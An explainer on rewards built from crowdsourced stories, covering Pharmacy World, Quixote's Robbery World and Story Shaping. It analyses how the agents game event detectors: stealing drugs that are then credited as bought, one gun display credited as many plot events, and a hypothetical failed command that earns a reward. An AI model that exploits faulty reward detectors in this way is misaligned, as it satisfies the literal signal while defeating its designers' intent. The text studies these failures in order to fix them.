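# Gaming event detectors in rewards built from stories

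## How a story becomes a reward signal

A narrative-derived reward is a rule for scoring a learning program that researchers compute from human-written stories instead of writing by hand. Stories show how people ordinarily behave, so a program that earns points for acting like a story's protagonist may learn the same habits. The scoring depends on an event detector, which is a rule or model that uses the program's actions or changes in its world to identify when a story event has happened. When a detector mistakenly registers an event that has not happened, the program still earns points, and training can then settle on whatever behaviour triggers the detector.

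The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, improves by trial and error. At each moment the agent is in some *state*, which is the set of facts about its situation that affect what happens next, such as where it is and what it carries. The agent takes an *action*, moves to a new state, and receives a number called the *reward*. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent gets more reward over time.

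Some rewards come at once and others much later. A *discount factor*, written $\gamma$ and set between 0 and 1, fixes how much the later ones count. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, training tries to maximise the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, ten points that lie five steps ahead are worth about 5.9 points now. With $\gamma = 1$ they count in full, and the agent gains nothing by reaching them sooner unless each step carries a penalty.

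### The pharmacy errand

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, two computer scientists then at Georgia Tech, argued for using stories in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016). In their example, a person too ill to leave the house sends a robot to fill a prescription. The robot earns a large reward for acquiring the prescription and loses a little for each action, according to a passage from the paper reproduced in everwas' blog post *How to train a robot to be nice* (2016). Waiting at the counter uses up actions, so the robot may find that the best policy is to rob the pharmacy.

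Suppose, for example, that the prescription is worth 100 points, each action subtracts 1, and $\gamma = 1$. A robbery that takes 20 actions leaves the robot with 80 points, while queueing and paying takes 60 actions and leaves it with 40. The robot can therefore prefer the robbery without any ill will. Riedl told the news programme The World (2016) that such robots are just trying to "super-optimize".

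A programmer could add a penalty for robbery, but would then have to think of every other shortcut too. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, argued that nobody can write out a society's values by hand for anything as complicated as the real world, but that the society's fiction already contains examples of people acting on those values. The proposal was therefore to reward the steps that people in stories take. In the version of the errand described in Georgia Tech's press statement *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), the robot earns reward for waiting patiently in line and for paying. Adding 30 points for each of these steps to the invented numbers brings the honest route to 100, compared with 80 for the robbery.

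Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, simulated the errand in Pharmacy World, a gridworld (a simulated map made of squares) with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent needs money and a prescription to buy strong drugs, needs only money to buy weak ones, and can also steal. Harrison and Riedl expected an agent rewarded only for getting the strong drugs to steal them, because that takes the fewest actions. They reported no run of such an agent, so the theft is a plausible prediction from the design of the reward. They did run an agent with story rewards. After 200,000 practice episodes, its policy was to get a prescription, withdraw money, buy the strong drugs and go home, and to buy the weak drugs if both attempts at a medical examination failed.

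### From sentences to payments

Researchers turn stories into a reward signal in four steps. They collect the stories, group the sentences into plot events, link each event to something the program can observe, and give a reward when the program observes it.

Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*, developed a way to collect stories and group their sentences into plot events. They paid anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write short narratives about one everyday situation, such as going to a restaurant. They asked for one activity and one verb per sentence. A program then clustered the sentences by grammar and word meaning, so that "John stands in line" and "John joins the queue" could be grouped as the same event. Even at this stage, similar sentences can describe different events. At the cinema, people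 wait in line for tickets and may later wait in line for popcorn, so Li and colleagues also compared how far into the story each sentence came.

For Pharmacy World, Harrison and Riedl drew a plot graph by hand. The graph shows the events and the orders in which they can occur, and it allows 213 different stories. They also linked the events to the simulated world by hand. Most events matched an action the agent could take. "Get prescription" matched none, so they linked it to the success of the Get Examined action, which fails a quarter of the time. The reward for reaching a new event in a story was 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that contain the event, so an event in half of them would give 5. Anything else gave minus 1 point. They found no general way to choose the 10; it produced acceptable policies in this world but might not in another.

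The tying step creates the event detector. Until then, "pays for the prescription" is a cluster of sentences, and a gridworld contains no sentences. The tying step turns the event into a predicate, a condition on states or actions that is either true or false, and the reward for the event depends only on that condition. Anything the storytellers meant that is left out of the condition has no effect on training. This loss hardly matters in Pharmacy World, where a prescription is just a successful examination, but a real doctor can examine a patient and prescribe nothing.

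### The event and the firing

Let $E$ be the substantive event the story's author meant, in this case a customer paying for a prescription. Let $D$ be the firing, when the detector reports that event and the reward arrives. Suppose the detector for paying fires when the pharmacy's till records a sale at the right price. Four cases are then possible, because $E$ and $D$ can each occur or not.

| | The detector fires ($D$) | The detector does not fire (not $D$) |
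|---|---|---|
| **The robot pays ($E$)** | Both: the robot hands over the money, the till records the sale, and the reward arrives. | Missed event: the robot pays in cash while the till is out of order, and earns nothing. |
| **The robot does not pay (not $E$)** | False firing: the robot keys a sale into the till without handing over any money, and the reward arrives. | Neither: the robot leaves without buying anything, and earns nothing. |

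Researchers who build agents around high-level events call the detector a *labelling function*. Some of these agents use reward machines, which are small diagrams of stages that record which events have happened so far and give reward accordingly. Most methods for learning reward machines assume a perfect labelling function, so that $D$ occurs exactly when $E$ does. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and, like the table, uses separate symbols for an event's presence and its detection. Two numbers describe such a detector. Its sensitivity, $P(D \mid E)$, is the chance that it fires when the event is present, and its specificity, $P(\text{not } D \mid \text{not } E)$, is the chance that it does not fire when the event is absent.

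Neither number gives the chance that a particular firing is correct. For that one needs Bayes' rule:

$$P(E \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid E)\,P(E)}{P(D \mid E)\,P(E) + P(D \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)}$$

When an event is rare, a surprisingly small share of a detector's firings may be correct. In an example from Parac and colleagues, a grid of 108 squares has coffee machines on two of them, and the coffee sensor has a sensitivity and a specificity of 99%. Over 10,800 visits spread evenly across the squares, the sensor would fire on 198 of the 200 visits to a coffee machine and, by mistake, on 106 of the other 10,600. Only about 65% of its 304 firings would be correct.

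These errors are accidental, and in that line of work they tend to hurt the agent. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) describes a mining agent that cannot reliably tell gold from a less valuable mineral. A false positive may send it to the depot without any gold, and it fails the task, so a better sensor would help it. Parac and colleagues likewise assume that the reward for finishing a task depends on whether the agent has really finished it. With a narrative-derived reward, the agent is rewarded when the detector fires, whether or not the event happened. The robot that keys in a sale loses no reward when the detector is wrong, so training does not discourage what it did.

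### How a detector comes to fire falsely

In *Specification gaming* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind define the wider problem of specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In a reward built from stories, the literal specification is $D$ and the intended outcome is $E$, so an agent that earns its reward through false firings fits the definition. False firings can also have other causes, some of which don't require a clever agent.

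Sometimes the designers, or the program they use to match story events to actions, tie a detector to the wrong action. If the detector for "pays for the prescription" is attached to walking up to the counter, every customer who walks up to ask for directions sets it off. The detector would fire falsely even for an untrained agent moving at random. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, found this fault in Quixote, a system that does the matching automatically. At one setting, Quixote counted a bank robber showing his gun as several plot events.

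The robot at the till instead changes what the detector reads. The detector may use a sensible signal that tracks payment well as long as only the pharmacist touches the keys. The detector can also be a person. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent in a grasping task that learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the human evaluator. They use a separate term, reward tampering, for an agent that manipulates the objective as it exists in the world, for instance by taking over the computer it runs on and setting its own reward to a high value.

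An agent can also meet the literal condition in an unintended way without tampering with the signal. Suppose the detector for paying fires when the robot holds the medicine and the money in its purse has dropped by the medicine's price. If the robot buys shampoo at that price and steals the medicine, the detector fires on accurate readings, though nobody has paid for the medicine. Krakovna and colleagues describe a real case from a Lego task. The designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the red block over. A fuller condition would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is easy to miss one of these requirements.

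The repair and the evidence needed both depend on the cause. A wrong tie needs to be replaced, a till that the robot can operate needs a lock, and the shampoo case needs a longer condition. A single false firing shows that the detector can be wrong, but showing that an agent learned to exploit it requires evidence that training moved the policy towards the false firings. The causes can also combine, since an agent may come to rely on a tie that was wrong from the start.

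### What stories leave out

Any hand-written reward can go wrong in these ways. Stories add further difficulties, most of which arise because people write stories for other people.

A writer leaves out what every reader knows. Riedl's example is a news report on a bank robbery, which includes only what sets that robbery apart from others. A system that learned from such reports would never learn what nearly all bank robberies have in common. Similarly, anyone who reads "Ann went to the pharmacy and came home with her medicine" assumes that Ann paid. A detector made from that sentence would check that the robot had been to the pharmacy and had come home with the medicine, and a robot that stole the medicine would pass both checks. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by asking workers for plain step-by-step accounts, but some workers still left out steps.

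The writer also does not know the agent's world. Some plot events will therefore have no counterpart there, as Harrison and Riedl note, and some of the agent's actions will appear in no story. If Ann thanks the pharmacist but the robot cannot speak, the designers can drop the event or match it to the closest thing the robot can do, though that match may be wrong. Thoughts raise the same difficulty because a detector cannot observe them, even though Riedl counts it as an advantage of stories that they spell out thoughts an observer could not see. In "Ann decided to wait her turn," the only observable fact is where Ann is standing, so the detector would respond in the same way to a robot that stands in the same place while it watches for an unguarded shelf.

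Dropping an event also causes a problem, because the agent fills the gap with whatever actions get it to the next reward most easily. Harrison and Riedl treat this freedom as a strength of the method, and for much of an errand they are right, since no storyteller would explain how to cross a car park square by square. But the same freedom lets the agent ignore things a storyteller left out because no decent customer would do otherwise.

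## Robbery World: plot events credited for showing a gun

In Pharmacy World, Harrison and Riedl matched story events to actions by hand. Their next system, Quixote, matches them automatically by comparing the wording of the stories with short descriptions of the agent's actions. They tried it in Robbery World, a simulated bank robbery. At the loosest of three settings, Quixote credited many plot events when the robber showed the bank teller his gun, including events for which the simulation had no suitable action.

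### The robbery without stories

Harrison and Riedl gave Robbery World three characters: John the robber, Sally the teller, and the police. John starts outside the bank and Sally inside. Characters can give each other things, pull out and show a gun or a revolver, shoot, open the cash register and put money away. Sally can also press the alarm or call the police. There are 97 actions in total, and a single policy chooses them for every character, one action at a time. The scenario ends when John leaves with the money, when the police arrest him, or when he dies.

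Harrison and Riedl first trained agents without any stories. One reward function gave points whenever the scenario ended, regardless of how. Under this reward, the best sequence of actions brought the police to the bank immediately, and they arrested John before he had any money. Discounting alone can explain why the quick arrest was best. An arrest takes two actions, and the shortest successful robbery takes four. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 point on the second action is worth 0.9 at the start, while the same reward on the fourth action is worth about 0.73.

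The other reward was given only if John left the bank with the money. He entered, opened the cash register, took the money and walked out. John interacts with Sally or the police in every story that Harrison and Riedl used, but here he interacted with nobody.

The event detectors fired correctly in both runs, because the police did arrest John in one and he did leave with the money in the other. But the rewards left out nearly everything that people expect to happen in a bank robbery, which Harrison and Riedl wanted the stories to supply.

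### From 60 stories to 350,000 plots

The stories came from *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs*, a 2013 paper by Li, Riedl and others about a program that learns from people's stories how a situation unfolds and then generates new stories. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were given the names John and Sally and wrote 60 accounts of a bank robbery, again in simple sentences. In one account, John shows Sally his gun and demands the money, she hands it over, and he leaves. Sally then calls the police, who catch him.

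Quixote uses that paper's method to group the sentences into plot events, discard any sentence that fits no group, and work out the orders in which the events can happen. It then lists the possible sequences, which Harrison and Riedl call *plots*. The 60 stories produced about 350,000 plots, most of which differ from others only in the order of some events. The number grows quickly because even four events that can happen in any order allow 24 sequences.

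### Matching sentences to actions

Quixote next links each plot event to an action a character can take. Each of the 97 actions has a label in ordinary English. Quixote uses word2vec to convert the labels and the story sentences into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Word2vec gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, and the vector for a sentence is the sum of the vectors for its words.

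The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how alike they are. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For a plot event $C$ that contains $n_C$ sentences, and an action label $A$, the similarity is the average cosine:

$$\text{sim}(C, A) = \frac{1}{n_C} \sum_{e \in C} \cos(e, A)$$

If an event contains three sentences whose cosines with an action's label are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the event's similarity to that action is 0.7. Quixote accepts every match above a threshold that the researchers choose. One event can match several actions, and one action can match several events. If an event matches no action, Quixote deletes it from every plot.

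Quixote's event detector for each plot event is a list of accepted matches. It fires when a character takes any action on the list.

Because the sum ignores word order, some mistakes are out of reach of any threshold. "Sally gives John money" and "John gives Sally money" contain the same words, so they have the same vector and the same similarity to every plot event. Harrison and Riedl do not report this particular confusion, but it follows from the formula. (Story Shaping, a later method, compares knowledge graphs instead of sums of words.)

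Shared words also push scores up. If every word had a vector of length 1 and different words were at right angles, "John sees Sally" and "John shows Sally gun" would have a cosine of $2/\sqrt{3 \times 4}$, or about 0.58, because they share two words. If "sees" and "shows" were slightly related, with a cosine of 0.3, the score would rise to about 0.66. Two names and a loosely related verb would then be enough to pass a threshold of 0.6. Harrison and Riedl don't say why their false matches scored so highly, so this is only a possible explanation.

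Similar weaknesses turned up in later detectors that compare images or video of an agent's behaviour with a written instruction. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" can receive similar scores because of the words they share. They also spoiled correct pairs of behaviour and instruction, for instance by swapping the order of two tasks, cutting one out or negating the instruction, and the models still gave them high scores.

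### Keeping the agent's place in the story

Quixote arranges the remaining plots in a *trajectory tree*. Each path from the root to the end of a branch is one plot, and plots that begin with the same events share the same first part of the path. The agent's current place in the tree is part of its state. An action earns a reward only if it matches one of the events directly below that place, and the agent then moves down to that event. The reward is

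$$r = \begin{cases} 2 \times \text{sim}(C, A) & \text{if action } A \text{ matches the next plot event } C \\ -1 & \text{for any other action} \end{cases}$$

Harrison and Riedl chose these values because they gave acceptable results in practice. They trained the agent for 500,000 episodes with Q-learning, which estimates the total discounted reward that will follow each action in each state. The agent tried many random actions early on and fewer as the estimates improved.

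The tree prevents an agent from collecting the same story reward again and again. Stories often mention things that people can repeat, such as entering a building. Suppose that entering the bank pays 1.6 points every time and leaving costs 1. An agent that walked in and out forever would earn

$$1.6 - 0.9 + 0.81 \times 1.6 - \dots = \frac{1.6 - 0.9}{1 - 0.81} \approx 3.7$$

points in discounted terms. With a discount factor of 1 the total would grow without limit. Carrying on with the robbery could easily be worth less, especially if the next event takes several actions to reach. With the tree in place, the first entry moves the agent to a new position, where the next event is something else. Walking out and back in then costs a point each way. If a plot has John enter the bank twice, he can collect the reward twice, but no more.

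### Three thresholds

Harrison and Riedl first chose the matches by hand. The resulting policy followed one of the plots in the corpus, so the method worked when the matches were right. They then tested Quixote with automatic matching at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Plots remaining | Nodes in the tree | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | A robbery in which the police never appear |
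| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Close to the behaviour with hand-chosen matches |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | Many plot events credited when John shows Sally the gun |

At 0.8, Quixote found no match between the police's actions and the plot events that mention them, so it deleted those events. The police could still arrive, but the agent earned nothing when they did, which makes this a missed event in the strict sense.

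At 0.7, Quixote also missed two events, Sally taking the money from the register and the police arriving. The policy included both actions anyway, presumably because they were worth taking to make later events possible. The police cannot arrest John before they arrive, for example. An agent can therefore make up for some missing matches if the simulation's rules require the missing steps.

At a threshold of 0.6, the errors were instead false matches. Harrison and Riedl give the example of the plot event "John sees Sally". No action in Robbery World amounts to seeing someone, so the event should have had no match, and Quixote should have deleted it. But any label that scored above the threshold counted as a match. Harrison and Riedl judged that most people would probably find the resulting behaviour unnatural.

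### Why a false match can pay better

The rewards make an easy false match attractive, as an invented example shows. Suppose John can show the gun immediately, and that this falsely matches the next plot event with a similarity of 0.6. He earns

$$2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$$

points at once. The action that really carries out the event has a similarity of 0.8, but John must take three other actions first. Those actions cost a point each, and the reward arrives three steps late:

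$$-1 - 0.9 - 0.81 + 0.9^3 \times 1.6 \approx -1.54$$

The false match is worth about 2.7 points more. Weighting the reward by similarity, which was meant to favour good matches, has little effect here. Even a similarity of 1 would raise the real event's value only to about −1.25. If the real event needed one preparatory action instead of three, a perfect match would be worth 0.8, still less than the false match's 1.2. The weighting would decide the choice only if John could take either action right away, because the real event would then be worth 1.6 and the false match 1.2.

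This comparison covers only one event. If a later event requires the same three preparatory actions, the agent has only postponed them, and the advantage of the false match shrinks.

The tree does not prevent this, because its only record of what happened is the events the detector has reported. Each event is rewarded only once, but the same action can be rewarded as any number of different events. If showing the gun matched three events in a row at 0.6, John could show it three times and earn $1.2 + 1.08 + 0.97$, about 3.25 points. This would not count as repeating a rewarded event, because each reward would be for a different event.

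A false firing also moves the agent to the wrong place in the story. Once the tree marks "John sees Sally" as complete, the agent gains nothing by carrying out the event properly and would lose a point for trying. Reward machines have the same weakness. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* warns that the recorded stage can quickly drift from the true one when a detector makes errors.

### Setting the threshold

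Raising the threshold removes false matches but also loses real ones. In Robbery World, raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 removed the strange behaviour with the gun, but it also removed the police. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on whether false matches or missed ones do more harm.

Huang and colleagues studied this question in three difficult game environments. They built an ideal detector and made two flawed versions of it. One left out the reward at some of the places that should have had it. The other kept all the correct rewards and added a small one, worth 0.1 and available once, at places that should have had none. The added rewards hurt the agents more than the missing ones did. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, they also saw agents trained with an ordinary similarity detector concentrate on the easiest actions that earned reward, such as moving in a certain direction. These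 agents also earned reward for falling off cliffs.

Huang and colleagues' remedy resembles Quixote's design, since it gives a fixed reward once, and only when the score is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that most known correct pairs score above it. They also reduce the reward for an instruction if the detector reports it too often. This improved one detector's results by 67% on average and another's by 22%, although both got worse in Crafter, a survival game. They add that their tasks offered few other rewards, which may have exaggerated the harm of false positives, and that rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help an agent explore.

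A sample of correct pairs shows how many real events a threshold will miss, but checking how many false ones will get through requires wrong pairs as well. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, do something similar for simulated robot arms. They collect the detector's scores during the first 10,000 steps of training, treat them as background noise, and set the threshold at a chosen point in their range. They added the threshold because irrelevant actions often earned small positive scores, which an agent could accumulate instead of making progress.

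Detectors can also be checked directly against human labels. *VLAW* (2026) compared hand labels for 40 recordings of robot behaviour with a model's verdicts on whether the robot had succeeded. Asking the model for a plain yes or no produced too many false successes. Accepting a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced them. Quixote's threshold is a cosine rather than a probability, so neither value helps in choosing the other.

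A comparable check for Quixote would have taken fairly little work. A person could have read a sample of the matches accepted at the 0.6 threshold and crossed out those that made no sense, such as "John sees Sally". A person would also catch cases where word order matters, which no threshold can separate.

### A test that used the same matches

Harrison and Riedl judged a policy *consistent* if its best sequence of actions corresponded to a plot used in training. All the policies Quixote produced were consistent, including the one at 0.6.

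The 0.6 policy could pass because the test used the same matches as the reward. Suppose a plot contains "John sees Sally", and Quixote has matched this event to showing the gun. When John shows the gun, he earns the reward for seeing Sally, and the test also counts him as having seen her. A false match therefore could not make a policy fail. Harrison and Riedl acknowledged that the 0.6 policy was only "technically consistent", and they found the problem by reading its actions.

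Missed events had a similar effect. At 0.8, Quixote had already deleted the police from the plots, so a robbery without police could pass even though it might have failed against the original stories.

Harrison and Riedl judged the agents without stories by a different standard. They assumed perfect matches between actions and events when they evaluated the policy in which the police arrest John at once, and it failed because it skipped every event before the arrest. They did not report whether the 0.6 policy would have passed under the same assumption, so the difference in results is weak evidence that the 0.6 policy produced the better robbery.

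### Human ratings in Pharmacy World

People can judge an agent without using its matches. In a further study of Pharmacy World, subtitled *Using Natural Communication to Train Believable Agents*, Harrison, Riedl and Siddhartha Banerjee showed 83 participants pairs of replays and asked which agent behaved more like a human. The participants gave 199 ratings.

One agent in each pair was a Quixote agent with hand-made matches, trained on a tree of 827 nodes. The other was either a baseline agent, rewarded only for coming home with one of the drugs, or a "human" agent. To make the human agent, the researchers had three people play through the errand and copied what most of them did. The table shows how many people chose each answer.

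| Comparison | Medical examinations | Quixote more humanlike | Other agent more humanlike | Equally humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None fails | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Baseline | First fails | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Baseline | Both fail | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| Human | None fails | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| Human | First fails | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Human | Both fail | 8 | 20 | 5 |

Quixote did better than the baseline, with 74 of 108 ratings in its favour and 20 against. It did less well against the human agent. When an examination failed, the human agent kept trying to get a prescription before doing anything else, while the Quixote agent went to the bank between attempts because that was more efficient. Harrison and Riedl suspect that people found the Quixote agent's behaviour less natural.

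The ratings contain some noise. When no examination failed, the Quixote and human agents behaved identically, yet 12 of the 33 participants said one was more humanlike. Such random preferences cannot explain the wide gap between Quixote and the baseline, but they matter for smaller differences.

These ratings support rewards built from stories when the matches are correct, but they do not apply to the automatic matches in Robbery World. Harrison and Riedl remarked that people would find the 0.6 policy unnatural, but they did not test this with participants.

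### When stealing counts as buying

In the same Pharmacy World study, Harrison and Riedl also tested the effect of faulty matches by deleting one event at a time from the tree and training a new agent each time. The agents still behaved acceptably in most cases, but they stole when the missing event was withdrawing money, buying the strong drugs or buying the weak drugs. Each of these has a shorter, dishonest alternative, and the agent took it when the honest version earned no reward. No detector fired falsely in these runs, because the detector for the missing event no longer existed.

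Harrison and Riedl then matched events to actions automatically, again with word2vec. Many wrong matches did no harm. For example, "Go to pharmacy" matched both entering and leaving the pharmacy, but an agent can never do both at once, so its policy stayed the same. "Buy strong drugs" caused a more serious problem because it matched both purchasing the drugs and picking them up, which is theft if the agent has not asked for them first.

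Buying the drugs takes one more step than picking them up, since the agent must request them. Suppose the event is worth 5 points, every other action loses 1 point, and there is no discounting. Buying then earns 4 points and theft earns 5. Harrison and Riedl found that the agent stole unless the reward for purchasing made up for the extra step. They suggested weighting each reward by the confidence of its match. If the weights were 0.9 for purchasing and 0.6 for picking up, buying would earn $4.5 - 1 = 3.5$ points and theft would earn 3. If the weight for purchasing were 0.7 instead, buying would earn 2.5 points and the agent would steal.

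In this example, the weights must differ by more than 0.2 to keep the agent from gaming the detector. Robbery World already used such weights, but its base reward was only 2 points, so they influenced the agent's choice much less.

In comments quoted in the forum post *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl said that Quixote had not learned "do not steal" and "simply prefers to not steal". The pharmacy results fit that description, since whether the agent stole depended on the size of the rewards, and a small change in them was enough to make it steal.

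### Mislabelling or gaming

Quixote made the false matches in Robbery World before training began, using the wording of the stories and labels. The original fault was therefore mislabelling, and no agent had to discover it.

The result also fits Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming, which applies regardless of where the error came from. It is harder to establish that the agent learned to exploit the false matches. Robbers in the stories do show their guns, so some of the credit for this action was probably correct. Establishing exploitation would require knowing that John showed the gun more often, or skipped more of the real events, than he would have with correct matches.

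Comparing the thresholds gives some evidence that the agent exploited false matches. John's behaviour at 0.7 was close to his behaviour with hand-made matches, and at 0.6 it became strange. But lowering the threshold also increased the number of plots from 52 to 2,936, so the false matches were not the only change. A better experiment would correct only the matches for showing the gun and retrain the agent.

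Pharmacy World provides stronger evidence. The false match between buying and picking up was always available there, but the agent relied on it only when doing so earned more reward. When buying earned enough reward, the agent bought the drugs. Otherwise, it learned to steal them and collected the reward for buying.

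## Story Shaping: rewarding matches between two knowledge graphs

Quixote turned each sentence into a sum of word vectors, which discards the information about who did what to whom. Peng, Cui and colleagues, including Riedl, kept that information in the later *Story Shaping* (2023). They turned a single story into a knowledge graph, a set of subject-relation-object triples such as (You, DRINK, coffee). The agent builds a second knowledge graph as it plays and earns a reward when it adds a triple that also appears in the story's graph.

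They tested the method in text games, in which the player reads descriptions of the surroundings and types short commands. In one, *9:05*, a man wakes to a phone call telling him to go to work. He can shower, eat and change his clothes first, but the player only has to get him to work to win.

An agent rewarded only for winning gets a higher return by skipping the shower. Peng and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, so a 5-point win on the seventh step is worth about 2.7 points at the start, while the same win on the sixteenth step is worth about 1.0. The story reward has to make up this difference for the agent to prefer the longer route.

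### Following one triple

Given the sentence "I drink coffee in the kitchen", a language model first labels who is drinking, what they drink and where. The program then replaces the verb with a category from VerbAtlas, a catalogue of verb meanings. This gives two triples, (You, DRINK, coffee) and (You, in, kitchen). The verb category also stands in for effects that the program can't work out, such as the coffee being gone.

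During the game, a second language model uses the game's text to answer questions such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?", and the answers become triples in the agent's own graph. When the agent drinks coffee, (You, DRINK, coffee) joins them. The program finds the same triple in the story's graph and pays

$$r^s_t = n \times \rho$$

where $n$ is the number of new triples that match and $\rho$ is a fixed positive amount. One match pays $\rho$. The agent's whole reward at that step is

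$$r'_t = r_t + \alpha r^s_t + \beta r^e_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the game's own score, $r^e_t$ is a reward for adding triples the agent has never had before, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The last two terms are intrinsic rewards, meaning they are added to the task's own reward to encourage a kind of behaviour.

The event detector is therefore a lookup that fires when a triple added to the agent's graph is identical to one in the story's graph. It can fire falsely if the story's triple does not capture what the storyteller meant, or if the agent's graph contains a triple that is not true in the game.

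### Why only new triples pay

Some triples disappear from the graph and later return. Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues (2020), in *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue*, built Q\*BERT, the agent that Peng and colleagues adapted for *9:05*. In their worked example from *Zork*, the triple for the player's location disappears as soon as the player moves on. If every matching triple earned a reward each time it appeared, (You, in, kitchen) would earn the agent $\rho$ on every return to the kitchen, much like the bank door in Robbery World. Ammanabrolu and colleagues call this a reward loop and rewarded only new information to prevent it.

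Peng and colleagues likewise count only triples that are new in the current game. To do this, the program must compare each triple with everything the graph has contained since that game began. If it compared the graph only with the previous step's version, the kitchen would count as new every time the agent returned to it.

The rule limits how often a triple earns a reward but does not ensure that the triple is true, so a false match can still earn a reward once in every game.

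### What a triple leaves out

Peng and colleagues left out the order of events because some events can happen in any order and others may be impossible in a particular game. They let the agent find this out by trial and error. Quixote's trajectory tree, by contrast, rewarded an event only when it happened at its place in a plot.

The order of events can matter, though. In the story for the game *See Doctor*, the narrator has a cold, tries hot water and a shower, gets no better, and goes to the hospital. An agent that saw the doctor first and then went home for the hot water would match the same triples.

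The story's graph also contains only positive relations, so it can't represent things a character avoids. A later paper by the same group, *A Mixture-of-Experts Approach to Few-Shot Task Transfer in Open-Ended Text Worlds* (Cui, Peng and Riedl, 2024), shows how much of a story can be lost, because it includes several stories alongside the behaviours that were rewarded.

| What the character does in the story | Rewarded behaviour |
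|---|---|
| The adventurer buys a sword and armour | get_sword, get_armor |
| The hunter buys a skinning knife | get_skinning_knife |
| The adventurer slays a huge dragon after a hard battle | hit_huge_dragon |
| The thief steals the donations but avoids the priest | get_donations |

A hunter who stole the knife would meet the condition for buying it, as in the pharmacy example, and an adventurer who hit the dragon once and ran would meet the condition for slaying it. Cui and colleagues report neither behaviour, and their game may have offered only one way to get a knife. They describe the rewards as hand-made in one place and generated from the stories in another, so a person may have chosen these conditions.

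### A hypothetical false firing

Errors could also come from the agent's own graph. Ammanabrolu and colleagues tested their question-answering model on nine games, not including *9:05*, and between 8% and 64% of its answers were exactly right, depending on the game. An exact match is a strict test. In their *Zork* example, the player opens a small window behind a house, and the program wrongly records that the boarded-up windows on the north side are open, even though no agent was trying to cause an error.

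An agent could also learn to cause such an error. Suppose the story's graph contains (You, EAT, Pop-Tart), and the Pop-Tart in the kitchen is still wrapped. The agent types "eat Pop-Tart", and the game rejects the command. If the program adds the triple because the agent typed the command, the detector fires and the agent earns $\rho$ without eating the Pop-Tart. Unwrapping it would only delay the next reward, so training would favour the failed command.

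The published rules don't rule this out. Peng and colleagues let the agent type commands that may have no effect. They say that performing an action such as "drink coffee" adds the triple, but don't say whether the game must first accept the command. The rules for Q\*BERT's graph don't answer this either, because they cover only locations, possessions, directions and the properties of objects.

Other details make gaming less likely. The agent can only name objects already in its graph, so it could not claim to eat a Pop-Tart it had never come across. The text the agent receives also includes the game's reply, which the program could use to leave out failed actions. Peng and colleagues report no gaming of the reward, and their test results most likely mean that the agents did eat the Pop-Tart.

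### Results in three everyday games

Peng and colleagues compared agents trained with and without a story in *9:05*, *See Doctor* and *Shopping*, a game about buying clothes. Each agent played 20 test games. People then read a pair of transcripts and chose the one that showed more common sense.

| | *9:05* | *Shopping* | *See Doctor* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense score, with story | 3.90 | 3.70 | 6.70 |
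| Commonsense score, without | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Average steps, with story | 16.30 | 12.35 | 19.15 |
| Average steps, without | 7.25 | 6.30 | 14.30 |
| Readers who preferred the agent with the story | 63.63% | 66.67% | 53.85% |
| Readers who preferred the agent without | 9.09% | 8.33% | 23.08% |

Agents with and without stories both won every game of *9:05* and *Shopping* and 95% of the games of *See Doctor*. The agents with stories took more steps, possibly because they stopped to shower and eat, but the number of steps alone cannot confirm this because failed commands also count as steps.

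### What the commonsense score measured

Peng and colleagues describe the commonsense score in two ways. In the main text, it is the "total intrinsic reward accrued over a testing trial". In the appendix, it comes from a test version of each game that gives points for conditions they wrote by hand. In *9:05*, using the shower and eating the Pop-Tart earn 2 points each. The four conditions in *See Doctor* are drinking water, using the shower, seeing the doctor, and having the prescription in the inventory.

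If the score is the intrinsic reward an agent accumulates, it has the same weakness as Quixote's consistency test, because an agent that earned $\rho$ without eating the Pop-Tart would score as well as one that ate it.

If the score comes from the hand-written conditions, it depends on whether the game registers the Pop-Tart as eaten. A false detection would then raise the agent's reward without raising its score. Comparing reward with score would reveal this, but Peng and colleagues report only the score.

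The results fit the appendix much better. The maximum scores are 4, 4 and 8, exactly what two, two and four conditions worth 2 points each would give. Accrued intrinsic reward would normally include the reward for exploring, which need not stop at 4. The averages fit too. An average of 3.90 over 20 games is 78 points, or 39 of the 40 possible showers and Pop-Tarts, while the agent without a story got 4 of 40. If this reading is right, the false breakfast cannot have been common in *9:05*.

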